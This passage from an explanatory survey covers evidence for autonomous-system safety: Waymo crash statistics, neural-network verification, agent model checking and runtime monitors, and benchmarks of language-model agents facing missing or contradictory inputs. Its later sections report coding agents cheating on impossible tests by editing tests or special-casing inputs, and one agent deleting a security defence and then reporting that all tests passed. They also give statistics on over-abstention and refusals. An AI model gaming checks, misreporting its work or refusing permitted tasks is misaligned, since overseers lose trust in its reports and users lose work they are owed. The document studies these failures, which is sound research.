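The last row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. Even if Waymo was lucky, its true rate is unlikely to average more than nine crashes over the same distance, which would still be a reduction of about 85%. Evidence from a single city can be much weaker. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have none about 15% of the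 time.

Human drivers don't report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human benchmark rate on the assumption that 32% go unreported. This adjustment is debatable, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%.

A peer-reviewed comparison by Kusano and colleagues, who include Waymo researchers, covers an earlier 56.7 million miles of the record. It appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. According to Waymo, the study found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

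The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. It accounts for unreported crashes by counting only the driverless crashes that, judging from their descriptions, a reasonable person might have reported to the police, rather than by raising the human rate. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is based on only 14 crashes, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 89%. The study was a preprint when IIHS released it in July 2026, but it reaches much the same result as Waymo by a different method.

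Teoh and colleagues also found no fatal Waymo crashes, but this is weak evidence that Waymo's fleet is safer than human drivers. At the human rate they measured, a fleet would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance and would have none a third of the time.

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from robotaxis having no occupants to injure, rather than from driving skill. Almost half the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%.

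Together, the studies support the claim that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on the city streets where they operate. Waymo's own longer record supports the same claim for serious injuries. The studies don't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver, since the human average includes drunk and distracted ones. They also don't cover other companies, snow or freeways. IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

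### Why the average says little about floods and blackouts

An injury-crash rate averaged over hundreds of millions of miles reflects almost entirely ordinary driving, so it can stay low even if the car fails every time it meets a rare hazard. Suppose a car came to a flooded road once in every million miles, drove into the water every time and injured someone one time in ten. Over 271 million miles, this would add 27 injury crashes and raise Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles, still 80% below the human benchmark.

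This is plausible. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports both the flooded-road recall mentioned earlier, which affected 3,791 cars, and Waymo's favourable record over 170 million miles. The recall and the record don't contradict each other. Only two of the 64 crashes in the IIHS comparison happened on wet roads, so that study provides little evidence about rain either, let alone floods.

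Blackouts cause a further problem, because the bound assumes independent trials. In the San Francisco blackout, hundreds of Waymo's cars faced the same conditions and relied on the same remote staff. However many miles they drove, that was only one trial of whether the fleet can cope with a city-wide blackout. If an operator came through three such blackouts without trouble, the exact formula would support only a claim that its chance of failing in the next one is below 63%. The operator would need to come through 59 without trouble to support a claim that the chance is below 5%.

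Crash statistics also miss the harm that stopped robotaxis can cause in a blackout. If one delays an ambulance for 40 minutes, the count of injury crashes doesn't change. Koopman argues more broadly in Infobae that safety dashboards can serve as public relations that play down edge cases and traffic jams. That is a fair criticism of how people use the averages, but it gives no reason to doubt the reduction in injuries.

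### What an update does to old evidence

A fleet's record combines many versions of its software. Waymo pools them because splitting the miles would leave too few for each version, and it notes that recent miles make up most of the total. Pooling is reasonable for measuring what the service has done so far. Predicting the next version's behavior from that record also requires assuming that the update hasn't made anything much worse.

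Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. They also give a formula for development methods that helps to judge the risk of an update. If *n* out of *n* attempts have succeeded and nothing else is known, the chance that the next will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 48 good updates out of 48, the chance that the next is good is 49/50, or 98%. An engineer who relied on this history alone could be at most 98% confident in the new version before it had driven anywhere, however many failure-free miles the old version had driven.

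The new version's own driving also provides evidence, but only until the next update. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks, so that each version covers 24 million miles. At Waymo's average rate, a version would have about 16 injury crashes in that distance, compared with 90 at the human rate, so a version as bad as human drivers would be noticeable within a week or two. But 24 million miles without a death would support only the claim that the death rate is below 12.5 per 100 million miles, which is more than eleven times RAND's human rate.

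Statistical models can track improvement across versions, but they too can miss a change for the worse. Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted several to 51 months of Waymo's early road tests, using the 528 occasions when a human driver took over. After correcting the models for their past errors, they estimated a 50% chance that the next takeover would come within 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They caution that if the latest update had made the car far worse, such a model wouldn't reflect it until the next failure.

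How much earlier test evidence still applies after an update depends on what the update could have affected. A new voice for passenger announcements shouldn't change how the car brakes, and engineers may be able to show that it can't. The effects of changes to driving software are harder to limit. The update that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses didn't change the rules about buses. Even so, failure-free miles driven under those rules before the update were no longer good evidence that the cars would stay stopped for a bus.

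## Proving safety when the environment is only partly known

Each test covers one combination of inputs. If a car waits for a cyclist 6 metres behind it and for another 7 metres behind, neither test shows what the car would do at 6.5 metres. A falsification search can look for a failure in between, but it can't rule one out. A formal proof can, because it covers every input in a stated set. To write one, engineers have to state exactly what the system may receive and how its surroundings may behave, and both are harder to state when information is missing.

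### One neuron with a missing input

A neural network consists of many small calculations called neurons. A common kind multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. For example:

*y* = max(0, 2*a* − *b*)

Suppose *a* and *b* are sensor readings on a scale from 0 to 1, and *y*, which must never exceed 1, sets how hard a car accelerates. A test with both readings at 0.5 gives *y* = 0.5, so the car passes for that one pair of readings.

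Interval propagation calculates with ranges instead of single values. If both readings lie between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2*a* lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The smallest possible value of 2*a* − *b* is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the largest is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. So *y* lies between 0.2 and 0.8, which proves that the car respects the limit for every pair of readings in those ranges.

Now suppose sensor *b* fails, so that *b* may be anything from 0 to 1. Then 2*a* − *b* can range from −0.2 to 1.2, and *y* from 0 to 1.2. Engineers can no longer prove the limit, because *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0 would break it. A cruder sensor can restore the proof if it guarantees that *b* is at least 0.2, because the largest possible *y* is then 1 again.

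Real software has to give the neuron some number when a reading is missing. If it always substitutes 0.5 for *b*, then *y* lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the proof succeeds. But the proof doesn't show that the output is right for the true value of *b*. If *a* is 0.4 and the true value of *b* is 0.9, a working sensor would have led to *y* = 0, but with the substitute the car accelerates at 0.3.

In a larger network, a failed proof doesn't always mean the property is false. Suppose both sensors work, and a later calculation, *z* = *y* − *a*, must not exceed 0.3. The ranges give a maximum of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the proof fails. However, *y* reaches 0.8 only when *a* is 0.6, while the subtraction used *a* = 0.4. The true maximum of *z* is 0.2. Splitting the range of *a* at 0.5 makes the proof succeed. In the lower half, *z* is at most 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and in the upper half it is at most 0.8 − 0.5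 = 0.3.

Missing data also requires more splitting. When *b* is known, 2*a* − *b* is always positive, so the neuron is just a weighted sum. When *b* is missing, the total can be positive or negative, and an exact proof may need to treat the two cases separately. With 300 such neurons, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of cases.

### ACAS Xu

The best-known early proofs were about networks of that size built for ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then replaced the table with 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes.

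Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that this was not enough for neural networks, because they also produce outputs for all the inputs between the tested ones. Their program narrowed the range of values each neuron could take. After it had split about 10% of the neurons into separate cases, the ranges were often narrow enough that the rest didn't need splitting. The table shows some of the properties they checked.

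| Situation | Required advice | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft directly ahead (two versions) | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| Other aircraft near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for the one network checked, in 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | No answer before the time limit |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample found after 11 hours |
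| Other aircraft distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" never rated worst | Counterexamples in 35 networks |

The single counterexample in the fourth row confirmed that the network disagreed with the original table, as simulations had also shown, and the plan was to retrain the network. The 35 networks in the last row needed no repair. They were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, which turned out to be acceptable, so the requirement was wrong. A proof tool can expose a bad requirement, but people have to decide whether to change the network or the requirement.

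These proofs cover only the advice. Proving that an aircraft following the advice avoids collisions would also require a model of how both aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left for later work. A proof about an aircraft directly ahead also does not help if a faulty sensor places that aircraft to one side.

### What current tools can prove

Proof tools have improved greatly since 2017, when one of the properties took 50 hours to prove for a single network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same 45 networks, with 186 questions and a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three tools answered all of them.

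The next table shows how the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did on these and some image networks.

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers | About 70,000 each | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

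A network's size is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. For VGG-16, the tools had to determine whether an image keeps its label when between one and all 150,528 of its pixel values change by limited amounts. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they use more complicated operations than weighted sums, and the benchmark's designers had already removed the easy images. No tool proved any of the cases for the traffic-sign networks.

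One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. This result is somewhat suspect. The designers had removed nearly all the transformer images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to catch, and ACT gave ten answers elsewhere that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Across the main competition, NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 such answers, and Vibecheck, which finished second, gave none. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

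Many proof methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a counterexample very close to the limit can appear or vanish depending on the software that runs the network. A proof about the original network also doesn't automatically cover the compressed copy that engineers install in a car.

A more basic difficulty is describing the inputs. Ranges of pixel values around one photograph cover small changes to that photograph, but nobody can write down ranges that cover every possible image of a cyclist. One benchmark in the competition gets around this by attaching a second network, which generates camera images of a vehicle from its distance and four other numbers. The proof then covers every image that the generator can produce from given ranges of those five numbers. The winner settled 20 of 21 such questions, proving 8 and finding counterexamples to 12. But the proof doesn't cover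 images that the generator can't produce, which may include those with the glare or mud that a real camera records.

### Proving what an agent chooses

It is easier to prove things about a system's high-level decisions than about images, because those decisions can often be based on a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as "the lane is clear". *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) proposes having a separate program, called a rational agent, make these decisions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in the program's memory and may be false.

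Their central requirement is that the agent never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe:

B(*φ* ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬I*φ*

In words, if the agent believes (B) that achieving *φ* will eventually (◊) lead to something bad, it does not intend (I) *φ*. To prove such a requirement, a program called a model checker explores every possible execution of the agent's code. Each time the agent requests sensor information, the checker tries every combination of facts that could arrive, so four yes-or-no facts give 16 combinations at each request. The engineers therefore don't need to predict how the world will behave, and the proof also covers missed detections and odd combinations of readings.

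In one example, they proved that whenever a robot searching for earthquake survivors believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The proof is still valid if the robot leaves because its sensors missed a survivor under the rubble. They couldn't prove that a satellite stays on its path, since a broken fuel line can push it off, but they could prove that once it believes it is off the path, it will form an intention to return. Failed attempts at a stronger proof revealed bugs, including one that made the satellite try to go to two places at once when a new order arrived during a repair.

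The method can also expose contradictions between rules. One rule requires an unmanned aircraft to turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on. A second forbids right turns near an aerodrome unless the aircraft is instructed otherwise. In the logical versions of these rules, an aircraft that meets another head-on while turning near an aerodrome can't satisfy both.

A system can cause harm through a false belief without violating its safety proof. Suppose a car is proven never to turn right when it believes a cyclist is in the way. If its camera freezes just before a cyclist arrives, the car's agent believes the lane is empty and turns into the cyclist. The proof still holds because it only covers what the agent does when it believes a cyclist is in the way. Fisher and his co-authors accept this and say that engineers must separately analyse how accurate the beliefs are. They argue that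 it still matters whether a system caused harm by accident or chose it knowingly. This division of work is sensible, but it doesn't make false beliefs less frequent.

Safety also depends on what the program does when a belief is absent. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a cruise-control agent that can accelerate if it holds the belief "safe" and does not hold the belief "driver brakes". If the "safe" signal is lost, the car doesn't start to accelerate, but if the brake-pedal signal is lost, the program treats the driver as not braking and may accelerate while the driver is pressing the brake.

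Engineers can make the system treat missing information as a sign of danger by requiring positive evidence for anything that permits a risky action. For the right turn, the agent could adopt the belief "lane clear" only after receiving a fresh image from a camera that has passed its checks. The model checker can then prove that the car never turns without such an image. This protects against a blank camera, and against a frozen one if the checks catch it, but not against a sharp, current image that is wrong.

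### Probabilities with a range

Some requirements allow a small risk, such as a chance of serious damage of up to 5%. Probabilistic model checking checks such requirements using a model that lists the states a system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. The checker uses those rates to calculate the probability of ever reaching a bad state.

When engineers don't know the exact rates of events, they can calculate risk using a range for each rate. In an invented example, a robot cleans underwater chains, working on each until it is clean. It finishes between 1 and 2 chains an hour and causes serious damage between 0.001 and 0.01 times an hour. The chance of damage before a given chain is clean is the damage rate divided by the sum of the two rates. In the worst case, this is 0.01/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99%.

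| Plan | Best case | Midpoint of each range | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean five chains | 0.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| Clean six chains | 0.3% | 2.2% | 5.8% |

With a limit of 5%, the robot may plan to clean five chains but not six. Both plans would have met the limit if the calculation had used only the midpoints.

*Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a simulated underwater robot that inspects six mooring chains at a floating wind farm. If growth hides a chain, the robot cleans it with a water jet. An attempt can succeed, fail or cause catastrophic damage, and after a failure the robot can retry or move on. Cleaning or skipping each of the six chains gives 2⁶ = 64 possible plans. The robot looks for the plan that cleans the most chains while keeping the probability of mission failure at or below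 5% and the expected energy use within what is left in the battery.

It repeats this check before every cleaning attempt, using what it has learned so far. At the third chain of one simulated mission, eight plans included cleaning that chain.

| Attempt at the third chain | Plans within both limits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | Failed |
| Second | 7 | Failed |
| Third | 5 | Cleaned |

Each failure used energy and lowered the robot's estimate of how reliably it could clean that chain. After enough failures, the robot would have had no plan left and would have skipped the chain.

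The intervals for some events are better supported than others. Failed cleanings happen often enough for the robot to learn from them. Catastrophic damage should never happen, so the interval for it comes from the engineers' starting beliefs and the time that has passed without damage. If those beliefs are too optimistic, the 5% limit will be too optimistic as well. The researchers also treated the rates for travel and inspection as known.

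Learning adjusts the rates but not the list of states, which engineers write before the mission. That list has no state for a robot tangled in a fishing net. The calculation therefore gives getting tangled a probability of zero, however wide the other intervals are.

### Turning assumptions into monitors

Every proof described here depends on a model of the environment, which may be ranges for readings, a list of possible perceptions or a set of states and rates. Engineers often add assumptions to keep the proof manageable. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, give the example of assuming that a driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time. Software that crashes when someone presses both pedals could then be proved safe and still fail in a real car.

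One solution is to use the same written assumptions twice, first to limit the cases that the model checker explores and then to generate a monitor that runs alongside the finished system. The monitor checks each new belief and action and reports an error as soon as one breaks an assumption.

In the 2021 version of the cruise-control study, the agent can receive any combination of four facts: conditions are safe, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, and the driver is braking. With no assumptions about these facts, the checker explored 7,378 states in about 12 minutes to prove that the car always eventually believes either that conditions are safe or that it is braking. The researchers then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, which removes 4 of the 16 combinations, and that the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated. With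 these assumptions, the checker explored 2,947 states and finished the proof in four and a half minutes.

They also changed the program so that it could no longer override the driver. Without assumptions, the property was false, because a driver who kept accelerating in unsafe conditions would prevent the car from ever braking. With the assumption that drivers don't do this, the checker proved the property. In a simulator, accelerating in unsafe conditions caused a crash, and the monitor reported the violation at the moment of acceleration.

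The monitor needed about half a millisecond per event and hardly any extra memory. If it reports during testing that an assumption has failed, engineers can correct the assumption and repeat the proof. In operation, Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a person or a failsafe system, or having the software reassess whether it is still safe. A simplex arrangement could use the report as its trigger. The report means only that the proof no longer applies. The cause could be a driver who briefly touches both pedals or one who is about to crash, so the response has to suit both cases.

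### What no monitor was built to see

The monitor can check only what is in the model. Suppose the cruise-control car reaches a patch of ice. The belief "safe" disappears, the agent brakes, and the car slides on. The monitor reports nothing, because the assumptions allow each of these events and it has no variable for grip with which to express a rule. It also compares beliefs with each other rather than with the road, so if the belief "safe" is false and the driver accelerates, it again finds no violation.

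Engineers can sometimes detect a cause that is missing from their model by monitoring its effects. Ferrando and colleagues' language for writing assumptions includes a rule that a certain belief must follow a certain action. If engineers added a belief "slowing" and required it after "brake", the monitor would report a problem on ice, on spilled oil or with worn brakes, although none of these is in the model. It would do so only after the brakes had failed to slow the car, and only because somebody had thought of measuring deceleration. A statistical detector of unfamiliar input might detect the ice earlier, but there is no proof that it will.

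Some hazards have no such effect to measure. In the police traffic break on Interstate 280, the patrol cars' weaving meant "do not pass". If a monitor's model contained only lanes, speeds and distances, a robotaxi could have pulled out to overtake without violating any of the model's assumptions.

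## Testing language-model agents with missing or conflicting information

The agents in those proofs base their decisions on a short list of yes-or-no facts. An agent built on a large language model reads text instead, and nobody can list every text it might receive. Engineers therefore rely mainly on tests, injecting faults into the text much as they would into a camera feed.

### What an agent receives

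A language-model agent works from its instructions, the documents it reads, the results it gets from tools such as databases, and its memory (notes saved from earlier sessions). The table shows how each can go wrong for a hypothetical agent that pays a small firm's bills.

| Input | Absent | Contradictory | Malformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Pay the supplier", with no name | "Pay all bills today" and "Pay nothing without approval" | A message that breaks off after "Pay everyone except" |
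| Documents | No contract on file | The contract says €400 and the bill says €4,000 | A scan with an unreadable amount |
| Tool results | The bank lookup returns no rows | Two systems give different balances | The balance reads "#Zx!!" |
| Memory | No note about last month's bill | One note says "paid", another "unpaid" | "Paid 03/04", which could mean April or March |

The garbled balance example comes from *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), which tests agents on 1,024 such items. In it, the tool reports the status "ok" and returns the garbled value as if it were a valid balance.

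The agent has four safe responses. It can ask for the missing fact if somebody available knows it, or abstain if nobody does. It can report a conflict that it has no authority to settle, such as the two prices. Or it can proceed reversibly, for example by drafting the payment and leaving it for a person to send. Stopping isn't always safe, because an agent that stops after paying a bill but before recording the payment may cause somebody to pay it twice.

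### Questions with no answer

Abstaining means declining to give a definite answer, and it includes pointing out what is missing. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The datasets cover six reasons to abstain:

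- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question assumes something false.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The background information lacks a necessary fact.
- The user's intention is unclear.

The researchers made some of the unanswerable questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary maths and science problems. They kept the originals as answerable controls. A small language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels for 88% of a sample.

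The main score was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made little difference, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason at length with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions' abstention was 24% lower on average. Giving one of them more room to reason made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The models' reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but they gave definite answers anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable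 problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

The researchers suspect that the training reward causes this. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 5% chance of being right still has a higher expected score than "I don't know". That explanation is plausible, but two pairs of models are limited evidence for a general claim about reasoning, and the models are now old.

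*Abstain-R1* (2026) finds that stronger reasoning models are not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions. It also reports that a model with only 3 billion parameters, trained to abstain and then explain what was missing, matched or beat much larger models without that training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions it has to answer from memory. It gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error.

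A low error rate can also be misleading when a model leaves many problems unanswered. *Relay-Bench* (2026) gave three models a set of long reasoning problems, and only 50 of the 90 responses contained a usable final answer. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the fewest answers and had the lowest error rate, with only one wrong answer. It refused every problem in one group that involved encoded text, apparently because of safeguards against misuse rather than uncertainty.

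### Scoring a model that always abstains

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the two rates testers need to detect this. The abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and the over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. In this invented example, testers give each of three models 100 questions of both kinds.

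| | Always abstains | Careful | Always answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Over-abstention rate | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Correct answers to answerable questions | 0 | 85 | 90 |
| F1 score | 67% | 84% | 0% |

If a test contains only unanswerable questions, a model that always abstains looks perfectly safe, and better than a careful model that sometimes answers. Adding answerable questions shows that the model that always abstains is useless, because it answers none of them.

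The last row combines recall with precision, the share of abstentions that were justified:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model that always abstains has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, so its F1 score is 67%. F1 ranks the three models sensibly here, but it depends on the mix of questions. With 900 unanswerable questions and 100 answerable ones, the model that always abstains scores 95% and the careful model scores 88%. Reporting the two rates separately is safer.

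*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reran AbstentionBench on 8,220 questions, 44.7% of them unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues focused on recall because the models they tested rarely abstained without reason. That focus was reasonable for those models, but it wouldn't be for a model trained to abstain.

The proportion of unanswerable requests is different again in real use. If it is one in 50, the careful model will abstain on 16 of the 20 unanswerable requests in every 1,000, and on 98 of the 980 answerable ones. Only 14% of its abstentions will be justified, because answerable requests are so much more common. Most alarms about unfamiliar road scenes are false for the same reason.

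### When asking is right

An agent can often get a missing fact by asking for it mid-task. *AM-Bench* (2026) runs the same tasks with full instructions and in six underspecified forms, and counts explicit requests for information or permission. *LHAW* (2026) removes details from long tasks and lets the agent question a simulated user who has the original instructions. It measures how often agents ask and how much each question improves the result. The second measure matters because an agent can ask often without learning anything. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models given only a prompt and no special training either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

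Whether a question was worth asking depends on costs. If an agent has a probability *p* of guessing correctly, a wrong guess costs *L* and a question costs *c*, it should ask when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose the agent has to delete one of two folders and is 90% sure which. If it deleted the wrong one, the user would lose 60 minutes of work, so guessing would lose 6 minutes on average. The agent should therefore ask if a question would take 2 minutes of the user's time, but not if the question would interrupt a meeting and use up 10. If the agent can move the folder to a recycle bin, where a mistake takes 5 minutes to undo, guessing loses only half a minute on average and the agent should go ahead.

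Two graders can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the agent should have asked a question, because they may differ on how bad an unnecessary question is compared with a failure to ask. The tester has to specify this in advance, or accept both asking and not asking in borderline cases. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a benchmark called HiL-Bench penalises both unnecessary questions and failures to ask. *AM-Bench* notes that waiting for a necessary answer can be right even though the task is still unfinished. A score based only on finished tasks would count that as a failure.

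Automatic graders also introduce errors. Suppose a grader is 88% accurate and is as likely to mistake an abstention for an answer as an answer for an abstention. A model that abstains on 95% of unanswerable questions will then score 84%, and one that abstains on 20% will score 27%, so the measured gap between them will be 57 points instead of 75.

### Tests that contradict the task

A coding agent usually receives a specification, which describes what the program should do, and automated tests that check it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes the tests contradict the specification. The "one-off" version changes the result that one test expects. If the specification implies that *f*(2) is 4, the altered test might require 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds the wrong one, so the tests require both 4 and 5.

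A language model wrote the alterations. Zhong and colleagues applied them to 103 self-contained programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and to 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix bugs in real software projects. For SWE-bench, they discarded any alteration that either the known correct fix or the unchanged original program could pass.

Zhong and colleagues instruct the agent to prioritize the specification over the tests and not to modify the tests. A run can therefore pass the altered tests only by violating the specification or tampering with the tests, and they count every such pass as cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test's input and returned the required value, or that counted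 the test's calls and changed its answer on the second one. In one project, GPT-5 created a type of value that counted as equal to any text.

Small changes to the setup had large effects, as these results from the conflicting versions show.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
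| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Permission to stop, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strict instructions tell the agent to stop and explain if a test is flawed. Permission to stop goes further by letting the agent request human intervention, which ends the run immediately. Without this option, an agent kept receiving messages about failed tests even after it had reported the conflict. The high rates before the change may therefore partly reflect the lack of a way to end the run. The option lowered the rate much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

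An agent that is allowed to stop could flag every task, so this test also needs solvable tasks as controls. Zhong and colleagues gave agents the same option on the original, solvable tasks and found only a small drop in performance. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero but also lowered performance on the original tasks.

Some passes may not be cheating. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) examined 349 SWE-bench tasks altered in the same style and found that 51 of the altered tests concerned behaviour the task description never mentioned, so a program that passes one of them breaks no written requirement. If the one-off tests in *ImpossibleBench* have this flaw equally often, up to 15 of GPT-5's 76 percentage points could be legitimate. The conflicting version avoids this problem because no program can legitimately return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

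### Newer models on impossible tasks

Biyani and Dvijotham report that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated on 81% of their altered SWE-bench tasks. In one example, an altered test required an agent to delete a security defence that the task had explicitly asked it to preserve. The agent deleted the defence, then reported that all tests passed.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) uses 20 small tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicts the task's specification. For example, a function that recognises palindromes must ignore punctuation, but one test expects it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Each model made 120 attempts, some under pressure such as criticism for repeated failure. The last column combines two of the published counts.

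| Model | Cheated | Cheated without clearly explaining the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 46% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

Kimi and Qwen cheated equally often, but Kimi's output usually included an explanation of what it had done and a request for the team to correct the test. Users can repair a violation that has been disclosed, so testers should score disclosure separately. The models' reasoning mentioned the conflict in 97% of the runs with cheating, so they rarely overlooked it.

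The instructions were less clear than those in *ImpossibleBench* because they told the agent to follow the specification but also said the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added instructions to prioritize the specification, leave any contradictory test failing and explain why, no model cheated in 280 runs. The original rates therefore measure how each model resolves an unclear priority, not whether it can follow a clear one. Both abilities matter because an operator can't write a rule for every conflict in advance.

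The zeros for the two Claude models are encouraging but cover only 20 small tasks, repeated under different conditions. Results on small tasks can be a poor guide to behaviour on large ones: GPT-5's rate was 2.9% on self-contained problems and 76% on real projects. An earlier Claude model, Mythos Preview, cheated on 37.5% of a different set of impossible coding problems, according to *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card. An instruction not to cheat lowered this to 20%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's screen, Claude Opus 4.6's rate was 24% without a similar instruction and 31.6% with one. Testers should therefore check such an instruction on each model and type of task before relying on it.

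Another approach is to find the conflict before the agent starts. Biyani and Dvijotham's program, SpecGuard, writes a formal version of the task description without access to the tests, and a separate formal version of the tests. It then tries to prove that no program can satisfy both. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard proved a conflict in 51% of the altered tasks and wrongly cleared 8%. When the same model judged each task directly, by majority vote over five attempts, it wrongly cleared 40%. SpecGuard gave no verdict on about a third of the tasks, and its proofs are reliable only if the formal versions are accurate. The researchers manually checked 60 formal versions and found 52 faithful to the originals.

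### Broken tools and stale data

*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tests agents on tasks that need several tools in sequence, usually four. It injects faults between the tools and the agent, including out-of-date documentation, timeouts, results that the agent's software can't read, and sources that contradict each other. The faults don't change the correct answer, which is the one the tools lead to when nothing is wrong. When sources contradict each other, the agent has to check that it has every source, convert the results to a common form and resolve the differences without relying on a majority vote.

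This gives the tester a clear oracle, but it covers only faults from which the agent can recover. An agent that never gives up would do well on these tasks and might do great harm when the data can't be recovered. The test therefore also needs tasks where the right response is to abstain.

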